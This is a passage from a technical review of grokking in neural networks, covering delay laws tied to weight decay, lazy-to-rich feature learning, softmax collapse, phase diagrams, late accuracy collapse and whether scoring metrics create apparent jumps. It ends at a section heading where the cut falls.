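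Grokking requires an intermediate amount of data. Kumar and colleagues show this with a simpler task in which the target is the square of one hidden combination of D inputs. A model with fixed features needs on the order of D² examples to generalise, while a network that learns features can do so with on the order of D. Their network never generalised with 50 examples and grokked with 120. With 500, test loss fell along with training loss. The starting features favour linear functions, so the network first fitted its examples with a linear function that was useless on other inputs, and test loss rose. Networks whose starting features suited the task less well took longer to generalise but reached a lower test loss, because they had to learn better features.

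The account fits the transformer less well than it fits these simple networks. When the transformer was trained with AdamW and weight decay, its loss soon diverged from that of its linear approximation, long before it generalised. Kumar and colleagues therefore describe the switch from lazy to rich training as sufficient for late generalisation but not necessary.

### A proof with large starting weights

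Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, prove when the switch happens in homogeneous networks, where multiplying all weights by c multiplies every output by a fixed power of c. In their proof, the starting weights are α times a fixed list of values, where α is now the scale of the weights. The outputs start at zero, and the weight decay λ is small but not zero.

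While the weights are large, the network can fit its training data by turning them very slightly. Weight decay meanwhile shrinks them to about α e^(−λt) times the fixed list, without changing their direction much. The network therefore stays in the kernel regime even though its norm falls a great deal. The regime ends when α e^(−λt) has come down to about 1, which happens at

t = (ln α)/λ.

With a learning rate of η, this takes (ln α)/(ηλ) steps, the same number that weight decay alone would take to shrink the norm by a factor of α.

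The theorem shows that, for any c between 0 and 1, at time (1 − c)(ln α)/λ the network classifies as the best kernel model would, in the limit of large α. At some time between (ln α)/λ and (1 + c)(ln α)/λ, the weights point in a direction that meets the first-order conditions for fitting the data with the smallest norm, which are necessary but not sufficient. The switch is therefore short compared with the wait before it, though it may still take many steps.

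The proof assumes infinitely small training steps and units with a smooth response, so it does not cover the units used in most grokking experiments. It also does not establish whether either solution generalises. That depends on the task, and for modular addition Lyu and colleagues give only experimental evidence.

They can say more about an ordinary multiplication table, where every row is a multiple of one row, so a few entries determine the rest. Their model builds the table as UUᵀ − VVᵀ, where U and V are weight matrices that both start as multiples of the identity matrix. They prove that in the kernel regime this model fills every cell outside the training set with zero, unless the cell's mirror image is in the training set. When trained on 5% of a 97 × 97 table, the model fitted those cells within about 10 steps, but its test loss dropped only after about a million steps.

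The order of events can also reverse. On a task where the early kernel solution generalises but the small-norm solution doesn't, a network's test accuracy first reached 100% and then fell to nearly 50%. Lyu and colleagues call this misgrokking. Weight decay therefore favours solutions with a small norm, whether or not they generalise.

For modular addition, they trained a two-layer network by plain gradient descent at p = 97 with a training fraction of 40%. The learning rate was 0.002 and the weight decay 0.0001, so decay alone would take about 11.5 million steps to shrink the weights tenfold. Increasing the starting weights up to a hundredfold delayed the jump, as the theory predicts. Without weight decay, the network still eventually generalised perfectly, but test accuracy no longer jumped. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) likewise notes that without weight decay the switch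 tends to come much later and be less sharp. Power and colleagues' division run fits this description, since its test accuracy rose over hundreds of thousands of steps.

### The error that weight decay leaves behind

These results do not explain why a network learns new features once it already answers every training pair correctly. In *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026) propose that this learning is driven by a small error that weight decay prevents the network from removing. With a squared loss, the logits can give the right answers while still missing their targets, because weight decay keeps pulling them towards zero.

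They split the target into components, one for each independent direction of the kernel. The strength Λ of a direction measures how readily training changes the output along it. In a homogeneous network with one hidden layer and fixed features, the share of a component that remains as error is

2λ/(Λ + 2λ).

For example, at λ = 0.01, a direction with strength 10 keeps an error of only 0.2%, but one with strength 0.02 keeps 50%. The largest relative errors therefore remain where the current features are weakest. (Here λ is the weight decay divided by a constant from the loss.)

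For modular addition, Pracher and colleagues follow a single wave. If y is the size of the target's component and σ the error, which is negative because the output falls short, the strength of the wave changes at the rate

−aσ − 2λΛ.

The error strengthens the wave and weight decay weakens it. If a is a positive constant, the two effects balance at

Λ* = −λ + √(λ² + ay).

With ay = 1, this gives 0.99 at λ = 0.01 but 0.41 at λ = 1. If answering unseen pairs requires a strength of 0.5, a network with the stronger decay will never generalise. With weak decay, the remaining error is roughly proportional to λ, so the wave grows at a rate proportional to λ, and the waiting time in steps is proportional to 1/(ηλ).

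To test this, they trained networks on addition modulo 23 for 24,000 steps at each of 7,560 combinations of learning rate and weight decay (an 84 × 90 grid). Networks for which the product of learning rate and weight decay, ηλ, was small memorised the training data but did not generalise. Among networks that eventually reached 90% test accuracy, the time to reach 10% scaled as 1/(ηλ). A smaller grid of 1,890 transformers showed the same scaling for the time to reach 80%, although transformers are not homogeneous. In a separate run at p = 97, periodic structure in the kernel strengthened between steps 3,000 and 20,000, and training accuracy was already at its ceiling for much of that period.

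The timing is weak evidence for the mechanism. Kim derived the same scaling for models with fixed features, and Pracher and colleagues acknowledge that the scaling cannot show whether features changed. They also used the grid itself to fit the predicted boundaries between memorising, grokking and failing. The growing periodic structure is better evidence that features change late, but it doesn't show that the leftover error causes the change. The argument also depends on the assumption that a is positive.

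The first formula gives only the error that remains after a long time, which is zero without weight decay (λ = 0). Earlier in training, the error in a direction of strength Λ shrinks like e^(−Λt) under the same equations, so it lasts for a long time in weak directions. During that time, it could drive changes in the features even without weight decay.

### Unstable steps and rounded losses

A more specific explanation for grokking without weight decay concerns Adam, the optimiser in the division run. Like AdamW, it divides each weight's gradient by that gradient's recent size. Suppose a gradient has been almost zero for a long time and then settles at a steady value. With the averaging settings that Power and colleagues used, the next update to the weight is about 0.7 times the learning rate, and within 15 steps the updates grow to about 1.5 times that rate. The updates are the same size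 whether the gradient is 0.1 or 0.00001.

Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022), in *The Slingshot Mechanism*, attribute grokking without regularisation to repeated bursts of instability of this kind, which they call slingshots. According to *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025), Thilak and colleagues observed that jumps in generalisation come with unstable training and rapid growth of the weight norm. Theories of weight decay predict that the norm shrinks instead.

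Nanda and colleagues saw marked slingshots in their two-layer transformers, which had the same depth as the network in the division run. With weight decay, many of their one-layer networks grokked without slingshots. They suggest that slingshots act as implicit regularisation when there is no explicit regularisation. This plausibly explains the division run, but it can't explain grokking in general, because Kumar and colleagues' networks grokked under plain gradient descent.

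Rounding may explain why other networks without weight decay never generalise. With cross-entropy loss and no weight decay, nothing stops the logits from growing. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding a positive number below about 6 × 10⁻⁸ to 1 gives exactly 1. If only one wrong answer has a non-negligible probability, this rounding happens once the right answer's logit is about 16.6 above that wrong answer's. The computer then rounds the right answer's probability to 1 and the loss to 0, and the part of the gradient that raises the right answer's logit becomes 0. With 64-bit numbers, the same happens at a gap of about 37.

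Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) call this softmax collapse in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, and argue that it halts learning before the network generalises. They find that after overfitting, the gradient mostly enlarges the logits without changing any answer. One remedy is to replace the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows more slowly, which lets networks grok without regularisation. Another is to remove the part of each gradient that only rescales the weights, which makes networks generalise quickly.

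The remedies are stronger evidence than the diagnosis alone, because they restore generalisation without adding weight decay. They also suggest that weight decay sometimes helps only by keeping the logits within the range the computer can handle. Rounding can also set off slingshots, as it did in a one-layer transformer when Nanda and colleagues computed the loss less precisely and many gradients were rounded to zero. The result of a run without weight decay may therefore depend on the number format as well as on the network. Similarly, Ootani found that rounding alone decided whether some runs grokked.

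### A slow feature among fast ones

Late generalisation without weight decay also appears in a model simple enough to solve almost completely. In Gning and Dohmatob (2026), *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, each example has a label of +1 or −1, one core feature equal to ε times the label, and d features of pure noise. The model's output is

u · v · (core feature) + a weighted sum of the noise features.

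With 400 examples and 360 noise features, the noise weights quickly fit most of the labels by chance. The core feature's contribution grows slowly because ε is small and the feature's strength is a product of two weights, as in the look-up tables of Varma and colleagues. The delay in generalisation is on the order of 1/ε and can occur without weight decay.

The core feature is learned only if the noise features leave some error for it to correct. If there are more noise features than examples, the noise features fit every label exactly, and test accuracy stays at chance. If there are slightly fewer, such as 395 noise features for 400 examples, some of the noise weights also settle slowly, which delays generalisation further.

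Weight decay can prevent generalisation here. The final strength of the core feature, which is 1 when it accounts for the labels completely, is

1 − λ/(εq),

or zero if this is negative. The number q is the share of the labels' variation that the noise can't fit, about 0.1 in this example. With ε = 0.01, a weight decay of 0.0001 gives a final strength of 0.9, but 0.001 gives zero. A test accuracy of 95% needs about 0.83. Gning and Dohmatob confirmed by simulation that the network with the stronger decay never grokked.

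Their model shows that a slowly growing feature is enough to delay generalisation for a long time. Because the core feature is one of its inputs from the start, the model doesn't show how a network discovers features such as the waves used for modular addition.

### Grokking without a neural network

Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, produced grokking even in linear regression, which has no hidden units and therefore no features to learn. Each example had a useful input x and three useless ones, x², x³ and sin(100x), and the training set had only two examples. The starting weights were 0.0005 on the useful input and 0.9 on each of the others. Accuracy on unseen examples stayed well below training accuracy from about epoch 20 to epoch 1,000 and caught up at around epoch 2,000.

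Weight decay and the unusual starting weights were both essential here. The two examples could not determine four weights, so the model fitted the examples while keeping its large weights on useless inputs. Weight decay then slowly removed those weights. The case shows that late generalisation requires neither new features nor competing circuits, but it is too contrived to show that ordinary grokking works the same way.

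Miller and colleagues also found grokking in Gaussian processes, which predict the answer for a new example from the training examples most similar to it. Training adjusts the kernel, which sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. In one task, the label depended on 3 bits mixed in with 37 inputs of random noise. Removing the complexity penalty from the training objective stopped the grokking. Because its kernel changes during training, this model is closer to feature learning than linear regression is.

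They then added random bits to the inputs of a neural network learning operations modulo 7. From 10 to 40 extra bits, the delay before generalisation grew roughly exponentially with the number of bits. These useless inputs give the network more ways to fit the training data without learning the rule, as noise does in Gning and Dohmatob's model.

For modular arithmetic itself, the most informative case is a kernel machine. Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence in Non-Neural Models*, alternate between two operations:

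1. They fit the training pairs exactly with the current kernel, by solving a set of equations instead of taking training steps.
2. They calculate how the fitted function's output changes with each input, multiply the resulting list of slopes by itself to form a matrix, and average this matrix over the training pairs. The next kernel uses the average to measure distance, so that inputs to which the output is sensitive count for more.

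Training loss is zero in every round, and test loss stays constant over the first rounds. Test accuracy then jumps from near zero to 100%. Meanwhile the matrix steadily becomes circulant in blocks, meaning that each row within a block repeats the row above it, shifted by one place. An entry then depends only on how far apart two numbers are in modular arithmetic. The matrix now in effect encodes the order of the symbols, which the inputs never contained. Any circulant matrix also decomposes into the kind of waves that the circle algorithm uses.

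This machine has no weight decay, no optimiser that could become unstable and no logits that grow until they are rounded. It also computes its fit from scratch in every round, so it carries over no memorising solution for a later cleanup phase to remove. A gradual change of features is therefore enough to produce the delay and the jump. Weight decay and competition between circuits may still play a part in neural networks, as ungrokking strongly suggests. But Mohamadi and colleagues prove a limit for fixed features on modular addition that makes a change of features hard to avoid when training uses a small share of the table, whereas each of the other proposed causes has a counterexample.

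## How sharp the jump is and what controls it

Most explanations of grokking concern how long a network takes to generalise. Researchers have far less often measured how abruptly its accuracy rises once it starts to improve, which is a separate question.

### Delay and width

The delay is the number of steps between when the network has fitted its training data and when test accuracy starts to rise. The width is the number of steps the rise takes, for example from 10% to 90% accuracy. A jump is sharp if its width is small compared with the delay.

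Fixed accuracy thresholds don't suit every run. In the main run of Manir and Rupa, test accuracy was already 19.9% on the plateau, probably because of mirror pairs, so a threshold of 10% would place the start of the rise in the memorisation phase. A safer measure runs from 10% to 90% of the way between the plateau and the final level.

In Power and colleagues' division run, training accuracy came close to perfect in under 1,000 steps, and test accuracy rose between about step 100,000 and step 1,000,000. The delay was therefore about 100,000 steps and the width of the rise about 900,000. On a linear time axis, the rise takes up nine tenths of the axis. On a logarithmic axis starting at step 1, every tenfold increase takes up the same space, so the rise takes up only a sixth and looks abrupt.

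Nanda and colleagues' main run, at p = 113, was sharper. After a delay of 8,000 epochs, test loss fell during a cleanup phase that lasted from epoch 9,400 to epoch 14,000. The run lasted 40,000 epochs, so the cleanup phase takes up about 12% of a linear epoch axis but only about 4% of a logarithmic one.

A logarithmic axis is still useful for comparing runs of different lengths. If halving the weight decay doubles both the delay and the width, the curve keeps its shape on this axis and moves to the right.

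Averaging over several runs makes the rise look more gradual than it is. The four two-layer networks that grokked in Manir and Rupa's study had delays between 20,000 and 210,000 steps. Their average accuracy would climb in stages over nearly 200,000 steps even if each network jumped instantly.

### A steep fall without a delay

When Nanda and colleagues trained on 60% or more of the table, training and test loss fell steeply and together, without the delay seen in grokking. They also saw abrupt drops on other small tasks, including one that requires the network to form induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a repeated pattern. They argue that loss often drops suddenly when a solution is hard to reach, but that grokking also requires limited data and regularisation.

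They also suggest that the process ends quickly because weight decay removes the memorising solution faster as the network's progress towards the generalising one speeds up. This is speculation, and few experiments have tested what changes the width of the jump. In one relevant case, Lyu and colleagues trained a network without weight decay, and it generalised gradually instead of jumping.

### What lengthens the delay

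The delay is much better studied. Manir and Rupa varied weight decay, depth, architecture and the response of the hidden units on addition modulo 97, always with a training fraction of 20%. Weight decay had the clearest effect. The table shows their results for a four-layer MLP with 512 units per layer, trained by gradient descent with momentum for up to 400,000 steps:

| Weight decay | Runs that grokked | Mean delay (steps) | Delay × weight decay |
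|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0 of 3 | – | – |
| 0.00005 | 1 of 3 | 388,000 | 19 |
| 0.0001 | 3 of 3 | 220,000 | 22 |
| 0.0005 | 3 of 3 | 45,333 | 23 |
| 0.001 | 3 of 3 | 25,333 | 25 |
| 0.002 | 0 of 3 | – | – |

The product in the last column is nearly constant, as the delay laws predict. Manir and Rupa conclude that grokking happens only within a narrow range of weight decay. Their evidence for the upper limit is good, since the networks with a weight decay of 0.002 could not fit their training data. The lower limit may only reflect when the runs were stopped. If the product stays at about 22, a weight decay of 0.00001 gives a delay of 2.2 million steps, more than five times the length of the runs.

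The range was also much wider for their one-layer transformer, which they trained with AdamW. It grokked in all three runs at every weight decay they tried from 0.1 to 5, and they tested nothing higher. Its mean delay was 35,333 steps at a weight decay of 0.5, 65,333 at 2 and 24,000 at 5, so it did not fall steadily as weight decay increased. The delays varied so much between runs that three runs at each value may be too few to show a trend.

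Manir and Rupa's comparison of architectures is less conclusive. Their abstract gives the transformer's delay as 1.11 times the MLP's, but a later comparison, which they call definitive, gives 1.90 times. The ratio changed because the MLP's delay fell from 45,600 to 26,800 steps when they doubled its weight decay. The transformer's mean delay over five runs was 50,800 steps in both comparisons, although they attribute the change in the ratio to a poor choice of weight decay for the transformer in the first. In the later comparison, the transformer's delays had a standard deviation of 38,745 steps, so five runs are too few to establish even the larger ratio.

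Deeper networks may need different training settings to grok. In one experiment, four of five two-layer MLPs grokked, none of five four-layer ones did, and three of five eight-layer ones did, but the eight-layer networks were twice as wide and had connections that let signals skip layers. The four-layer networks failed to fit their training data, so they never reached the point at which grokking could begin. With twice the width, a quarter of the weight decay and three times the learning rate, all five four-layer networks grokked, so the earlier failures don't show that four layers is a bad number for grokking.

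The same settings affected the comparison of hidden units. Manir and Rupa mostly used GELU, a smooth version of the usual unit (ReLU). They also tried tanh, whose output levels off at −1 and 1:

| Four-layer MLP | GELU | ReLU | tanh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width 256, weight decay 0.002 | 0 of 5 grokked | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Width 512, weight decay 0.0005 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Mean delay at width 512 (steps) | 45,600 | 196,800 | 188,000 |

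Networks with GELU generalised about four times as fast as those with ReLU at the larger width, and the factor was similar on multiplication. The networks ended with similar solutions, since the five strongest frequencies held about 75% of the embedding's strength with either unit. In single runs, GELU and ReLU networks also had nearly the same average weight size when they generalised. With equal weight decay, the delay was 180,000 steps for ReLU and 54,000 for GELU, a factor of 3.3. Manir and Rupa say that the ReLU network took 6.9 times as long to generalise, but they compare runs with different weight decay.

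The optimiser can change the delay even more. In *Second-Order Muon Done Right*, Che (2026) compared Muon, which moves each weight matrix equally far in all its main directions, with Go-Muon, a variant that adapts these directions to the data. Each trained a three-layer transformer on half of the table, and both fitted the training pairs after about 65 steps. At p = 103, test accuracy reached 99% after 2,320 steps with Muon and 290 with Go-Muon. At p = 107, it took 4,520 and 220 steps. These are single runs, and Che chose the learning rates by how quickly the same runs grokked, so the exact ratios mean little. But they show that the delay can change by more than a factor of ten while the time needed to fit the training data stays about the same.

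### Four outcomes of training

Before *Omnigrok*, Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, had sorted training runs into four outcomes. The classification depends on whether training and validation accuracy (accuracy on held-out pairs) exceed 90% within 100,000 steps:

| Outcome | Training accuracy | Validation accuracy | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | above 90% | above 90% | under 1,000 steps |
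| Grokking | above 90% | above 90% | 1,000 steps or more |
| Memorisation | above 90% | stays lower | – |
| Confusion | stays lower | stays lower | – |

In one study, researchers trained networks over a grid of learning rates and weight decays and marked the outcome at each point. They called the result a phase diagram, after the charts that show whether water is ice, liquid or vapour at a given temperature and pressure.

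Liu and colleagues' simplest network adds the embeddings of its two inputs and passes the sum to an MLP, the decoder. They kept the embeddings' learning rate fixed and varied the decoder's learning rate and weight decay. With a high learning rate and little weight decay, the decoder memorised the training pairs before the embeddings had become orderly. With a high learning rate and strong weight decay, the network failed to fit even the training pairs, which they call confusion. Grokking appeared at settings between those that led to memorisation and those that led to comprehension, where the network generalises soon after fitting the training pairs. Liu and colleagues conclude that grokking is probably a result of badly tuned settings.

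A transformer trained on addition modulo 53 also showed all four outcomes. Moderate weight decay in the decoder made it generalise sooner. With strong dropout, it generalised in under 1,000 steps and the delay disappeared.

The borders in such a diagram look sharp partly by definition, since a gap of 999 steps counts as comprehension and one of 1,000 as grokking. In the addition experiments with the simple network, the validation set also had only ten pairs, so exceeding 90% meant getting all ten right.

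*Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) distinguishes grokking from comprehension differently. It sets the accuracy threshold at 95% and counts a run as comprehension if validation accuracy is at least 50% when training accuracy reaches that threshold. For example, if training accuracy reaches 95% at step 500, with validation accuracy still at 10%, and validation accuracy reaches 95% at step 900, the run is grokking by this definition but comprehension by the older one.

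The paper's diagrams for xʸ modulo m show how the outcomes change with the modulus, from m = 97 to m = 1,997. As m grew, memorisation became rarer and then disappeared, while comprehension became more common. Grokking occurred mainly at intermediate values of m. A table for a larger modulus has more cells, so the networks may have generalised more readily because they had more training pairs. (Whether the jump itself becomes steeper as the modulus grows is a separate question, which bears on whether grokking is a phase transition.)

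### A critical training fraction from geometry

Liu and colleagues also derived a critical training fraction for their simplest network. They used ordinary addition of the numbers 0 to 9, without taking remainders. Write E₀ for the embedding of 0, E₁ for that of 1, and so on. If the training set contains 0 + 4 and 1 + 3, the decoder has to give the same answer for both. Assuming that it gives different outputs for different inputs, the two sums must be equal:

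E₀ + E₄ = E₁ + E₃.

The four embeddings then form a parallelogram. With enough such equations, all the embeddings must be evenly spaced on a straight line. For the numbers 0 to 5, seven of the 21 pairs are enough, grouped here by sum: (0, 2) and (1, 1); (0, 4) and (1, 3); and (1, 5), (2, 4) and (3, 3). Once the embeddings are evenly spaced, the network gets an unseen pair right if the training set contains any pair with the same answer.

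To estimate how long this takes, Liu and colleagues replaced the network's real loss with a simpler one. It is the average squared error in these equations, divided by the sum of the squared sizes of the embeddings. Under gradient descent, the slowest part of the error shrinks like e^(−gt), so the number of steps is on the order of

1/(ηg),

where η is the learning rate of the embeddings and g depends on the training set. If the equations don't determine the line, apart from its position and scale, g is zero and the network never finds it. Above that point, more data raises g on average and shortens the wait.

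For the numbers 0 to 9, the theory predicts a critical fraction of about 0.4, or 22 of the 55 pairs. In trained networks, the time needed to form the line also changed sharply around that fraction. Counting equations explains this value. Ten embeddings on a line need eight independent equations, because two embeddings can be chosen freely and they determine the rest. A random set of 22 pairs has about 13 or 14 different answers, which leaves eight or nine equations.

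The same count gives a much lower fraction for larger tables. With the numbers 0 to 112, 336 of the 6,441 pairs (about 5%) could supply enough equations, so 0.4 is not a general threshold for grokking.

The theory also fits modular addition less well. When a network places numbers on a circle, as in the pizza algorithm, the embeddings of pairs with the same answer don't add up to the same point. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a decoder could treat such points as equivalent, but their loss doesn't allow for this. The general idea still applies that the training set has to constrain the embeddings enough, and that learning is slow when it barely does so. This is consistent with the steep increase in delay that Power and colleagues saw at small training fractions.

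### Jumps with more tasks or larger networks

*Learning to grok* (He, Doshi and colleagues, 2024) looked for a jump as the number of training tasks increased. Each task was to compute ax + by modulo 29 for fixed a and b, which gives 841 possible tasks. The network never saw a and b, so it had to infer them from up to 32 worked examples of the task, each with x, y and the answer. This is a simple case of in-context learning. Two suitable examples are enough to determine a and b.

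When trained on a small number of tasks, a six-layer transformer could solve new examples of those tasks but not other tasks. With about 256 or more training tasks, it could also solve unseen ones. Its accuracy on the training tasks fell as this ability appeared. Tianyu He and colleagues infer that the network had stopped recognising stored tasks and begun to work out each task's coefficients, a and b.

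The threshold depends on when training stops. With 256 tasks, the six-layer network learned to solve unseen tasks but lost the ability as training continued. With 512 tasks, the ability lasted. He and colleagues suspect that the network settled on a memorising solution in the first case and a generalising one in the second. They also had to choose tasks in related groups of four and represent every task equally in each batch. With randomly composed batches, the networks learned none of the tasks.

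Deeper networks did not always do better. A network needed at least two layers to solve unseen tasks. With 256 training tasks, the two-layer network could not solve unseen tasks at the end of training, the four-layer one could, and the six-layer one had largely lost the ability. The smallest network that works therefore depends on the number of training tasks, and a larger one can do worse if it has the capacity to memorise.

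This comparison covers only three depths, and Manir and Rupa's changed other settings along with depth. Neither can show how steeply performance rises with size, because measuring that would require testing many closely spaced sizes, with settings tuned for each.

### Losing accuracy after the jump

A network that has generalised can later lose the ability to generalise. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, Prakash and Martin (2026) trained two kinds of network far longer than usual. Test accuracy rose late, as in other grokking runs, and then fell again while training accuracy stayed at 100%. They call this anti-grokking, which differs from ungrokking because the training set stays the same.

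One MLP learned to recognise handwritten digits from 1,000 images, with starting weights eight times the usual size and no weight decay. Its test accuracy peaked at about step 1,000,000 and had fallen to about 50% by step 10,000,000. With a weight decay of 0.01, accuracy fell only slightly and then stayed near its peak.

The other was a one-layer transformer trained on addition modulo 113. Its average test accuracy fell from 97% to 68%, and one network examined in detail fell from 100% to 60%. The abstract describes the collapse as a return to chance, but chance is below 1% for this task and 10% for the digits. Prakash and Martin don't report how many runs collapsed or what weight decay they used in the modular runs, so we can't tell how common the effect is or whether ordinary weight decay prevents it in this task.

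In Prakash and Martin's transformer, three frequencies held about 89% of the embedding's strength at peak accuracy, but only about 12% after the collapse. Those three were still the strongest, and the average logits still followed them. The network had therefore not entirely lost the circle algorithm, although Prakash and Martin call the collapse catastrophic forgetting. Other components had grown and were apparently interfering with the algorithm, roughly the reverse of cleanup.

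They also propose a warning sign that needs no test data. They shuffle the entries of each weight matrix and check whether some directions remain much stronger than random-matrix theory predicts. Such directions, which they call correlation traps, can come from a few extremely large weights. The transformer had no correlation traps before the collapse and between three and seven per matrix afterwards. But traps also appeared in the digit network trained with weight decay, whose accuracy hardly fell, so their presence alone doesn't show how much accuracy a network has lost.

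Smaller setbacks can be temporary. Che's network at p = 107 dropped below 99% test accuracy again as late as step 4,470, more than 4,000 steps after it had grokked, but recovered by the next check. Manir and Rupa's main run, by contrast, stayed above 99% and kept improving slowly until it ended at step 400,000, about twelve times the number of steps it had taken to grok.

### Which features hold across settings

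The effect of training set size is the most robust feature. When the training set is small enough, networks of several designs fit it long before they generalise, and more data shortens or removes the delay. The inverse relation between delay and weight decay is less general. It holds for Manir and Rupa's MLP and for the transformers in the experiments on delay laws, but not for Manir and Rupa's transformer.

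Delays of a hundred or a thousand times the fitting time are specific to particular settings, as are the exact thresholds for data, tasks and depth. Steep rises are common, but their width ranges from about half the delay in Nanda and colleagues' main run to about nine times the delay in Power and colleagues' division run. The broad comparisons of architectures and optimisers measure only when accuracy crosses a threshold, so they provide little evidence about what makes the rise sharp.

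## Whether the choice of metric creates the jump

Accuracy rises only when an answer turns from wrong to right, so a network can improve for a long time before its accuracy does. A sudden gain may therefore come from the scoring, while the network improves smoothly. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that this explains many of the emergent abilities reported in language models. Modular addition is a good task for testing the idea, because researchers can score the same network in several ways on every unseen pair.

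### The argument from long answers

A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words, parts of words or single digits. Suppose each token is right with probability q, independently of the others. An exact-match score counts an answer only if all L of its tokens are right, which happens with probability q to the power L. For an answer of ten tokens:

| Probability q that a token is right | Average number of wrong tokens | Probability that the whole answer is right |
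|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

Most of the improvement in token accuracy comes between the first and second rows, but most of the gain in exact matches comes between the second and third. A score that counts wrong tokens would therefore show early progress that barely appears in the exact-match score.

Schaeffer and colleagues connect q to model size N by assuming that the loss per token falls as a power law, (c/N)^a, where c and a are positive constants. Exact-match accuracy is then

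e^(−L(c/N)^a).

A model therefore has to be L^(1/a) times as large to do as well on L tokens as on one. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) derives the same factor. If a is 1/2, an answer of ten tokens needs a model 100 times as large. Under this power law, the curve for long answers has the same shape on a logarithmic size axis as the curve for one token, but lies further to the right. Long answers therefore move the curve's nearly flat beginning into the range of sizes that researchers test, without making the curve steeper.

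Small test sets make the beginning of the curve look even flatter. A model with 0.1% accuracy has a 90% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions.

### Tests on language and image models

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument by having four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. Accuracy jumped with model size when the answer had four or five digits. They then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, which counts the tokens one must add, delete or replace to get the right answer, and the improvement became smooth. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as the formula predicts.

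These results are good evidence that exact match exaggerated the jump in arithmetic. They are weaker evidence that nothing abrupt happened between model sizes, because the curve has only four points and the largest model had 26 times as many parameters as the next largest.

For other tasks, "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" used published results from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. In a list of emergent abilities that another researcher had compiled by hand, over 92% appeared under either exact match or multiple-choice grade, which gives 1 if the model assigns the highest probability to the right option and 0 otherwise. This share is hard to interpret without knowing how often the same two metrics show steady improvement. A more direct test used tasks where Google's LaMDA models had shown a jump under multiple-choice grade. The jumps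 disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared distance between the model's probabilities and the right answer.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also describes jumps created on purpose. Networks of different sizes were trained to compress and reconstruct small photographs, and their average error fell smoothly with size. When performance was instead measured by counting the images whose error was below a cutoff, larger networks suddenly seemed to acquire the ability to reconstruct images. This shows that a metric can create a jump, but not that metrics created the jumps reported in other papers.

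The paper claims only that some reported emergent abilities appear to be artefacts, and explicitly allows that language models may have real ones. Schaeffer put it more strongly in Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage*, saying that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric".

### Answers of a single token

The answer to a modular sum is a single token, one of p symbols, so L = 1 and q to the power L is just q. The effect of long answers therefore can't explain grokking. But accuracy, like multiple-choice grade, still depends on which logit is highest, and this can also turn smooth progress into an S-shaped curve.

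Suppose that for p = 113, the right answer's logit is on average g units above each of the 112 wrong ones. Every logit also contains independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of one unit. The noise could stand for the memorising solution, whose effect on unseen pairs is arbitrary. Accuracy then depends on g as follows:

| Lead g | 0 | 1 | 2.5 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
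| Accuracy | 1% | 8% | 48% | 91% | 99% |

The highest of 112 noise values is typically about 2.5, so the right answer rarely scores highest when its lead is small. Once the lead is well above 2.5, the right answer almost always scores highest, and increasing the lead further barely changes accuracy.

A steady rise in g produces an S-shaped accuracy curve, but not the long plateau of grokking. Accuracy rises from 10% to 90% as g rises from about 1.2 to 3.9, so if g rises from zero at a constant rate, the climb takes more than twice as long as the wait before it. In Nanda and colleagues' main run, the wait before test loss fell was nearly twice as long as the fall itself.

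An accelerating rise fits much better. If g starts at 0.1 and doubles at regular intervals, it needs about three and a half doublings to reach 1.2 and fewer than two more to reach 3.9, so the plateau lasts about twice as long as the jump. Weight decay could produce such growth if it shrank the noise by a constant percentage per step while the generalising solution kept its strength. A plateau followed by a jump in accuracy is therefore compatible with a continuous underlying process.

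### Test loss also jumps

The usual check is to replace accuracy with a continuous score. Cross-entropy loss is continuous, and it registers progress on an answer that is still wrong. With only two candidates, the loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the right answer's lead over the wrong one:

| Lead m | −5 | −4 | −1 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 5.0 | 4.0 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.007 |
| Counted as right? | no | no | no | yes | yes |

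While the answer is wrong by a wide margin, each unit of progress lowers the loss by about 1. Steady progress during the plateau should therefore lower test loss from the beginning. But in Nanda and colleagues' run, test loss stayed flat for 8,000 epochs and then dropped. Mallinar and colleagues' kernel machines also had a flat test loss before their accuracy jumped. In Power and colleagues' division run, test loss rose for most of the plateau.

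In grokking, cross-entropy changes abruptly, so scoring answers as right or wrong can't create the jump. Many of the jumps in language models are different. Nanda and colleagues note that Wei and colleagues had found cross-entropy improving smoothly with model size on benchmarks where performance jumped.

Test loss doesn't rule out smooth, accelerating growth inside the network. A lead that grows from 0.1 to 1.2 units of noise changes the logits much less than its later growth does, so the loss would also fall slowly at first. Average loss can also mislead because a few very bad answers can raise it sharply. If 90 pairs have a loss of 0.1 and ten have a loss of 30, the average is 3.1, even though the network may get 90% of the pairs right. In grokking, however, accuracy is also low during the plateau, so a few very bad answers can't explain the high test loss.

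### What moves before the jump

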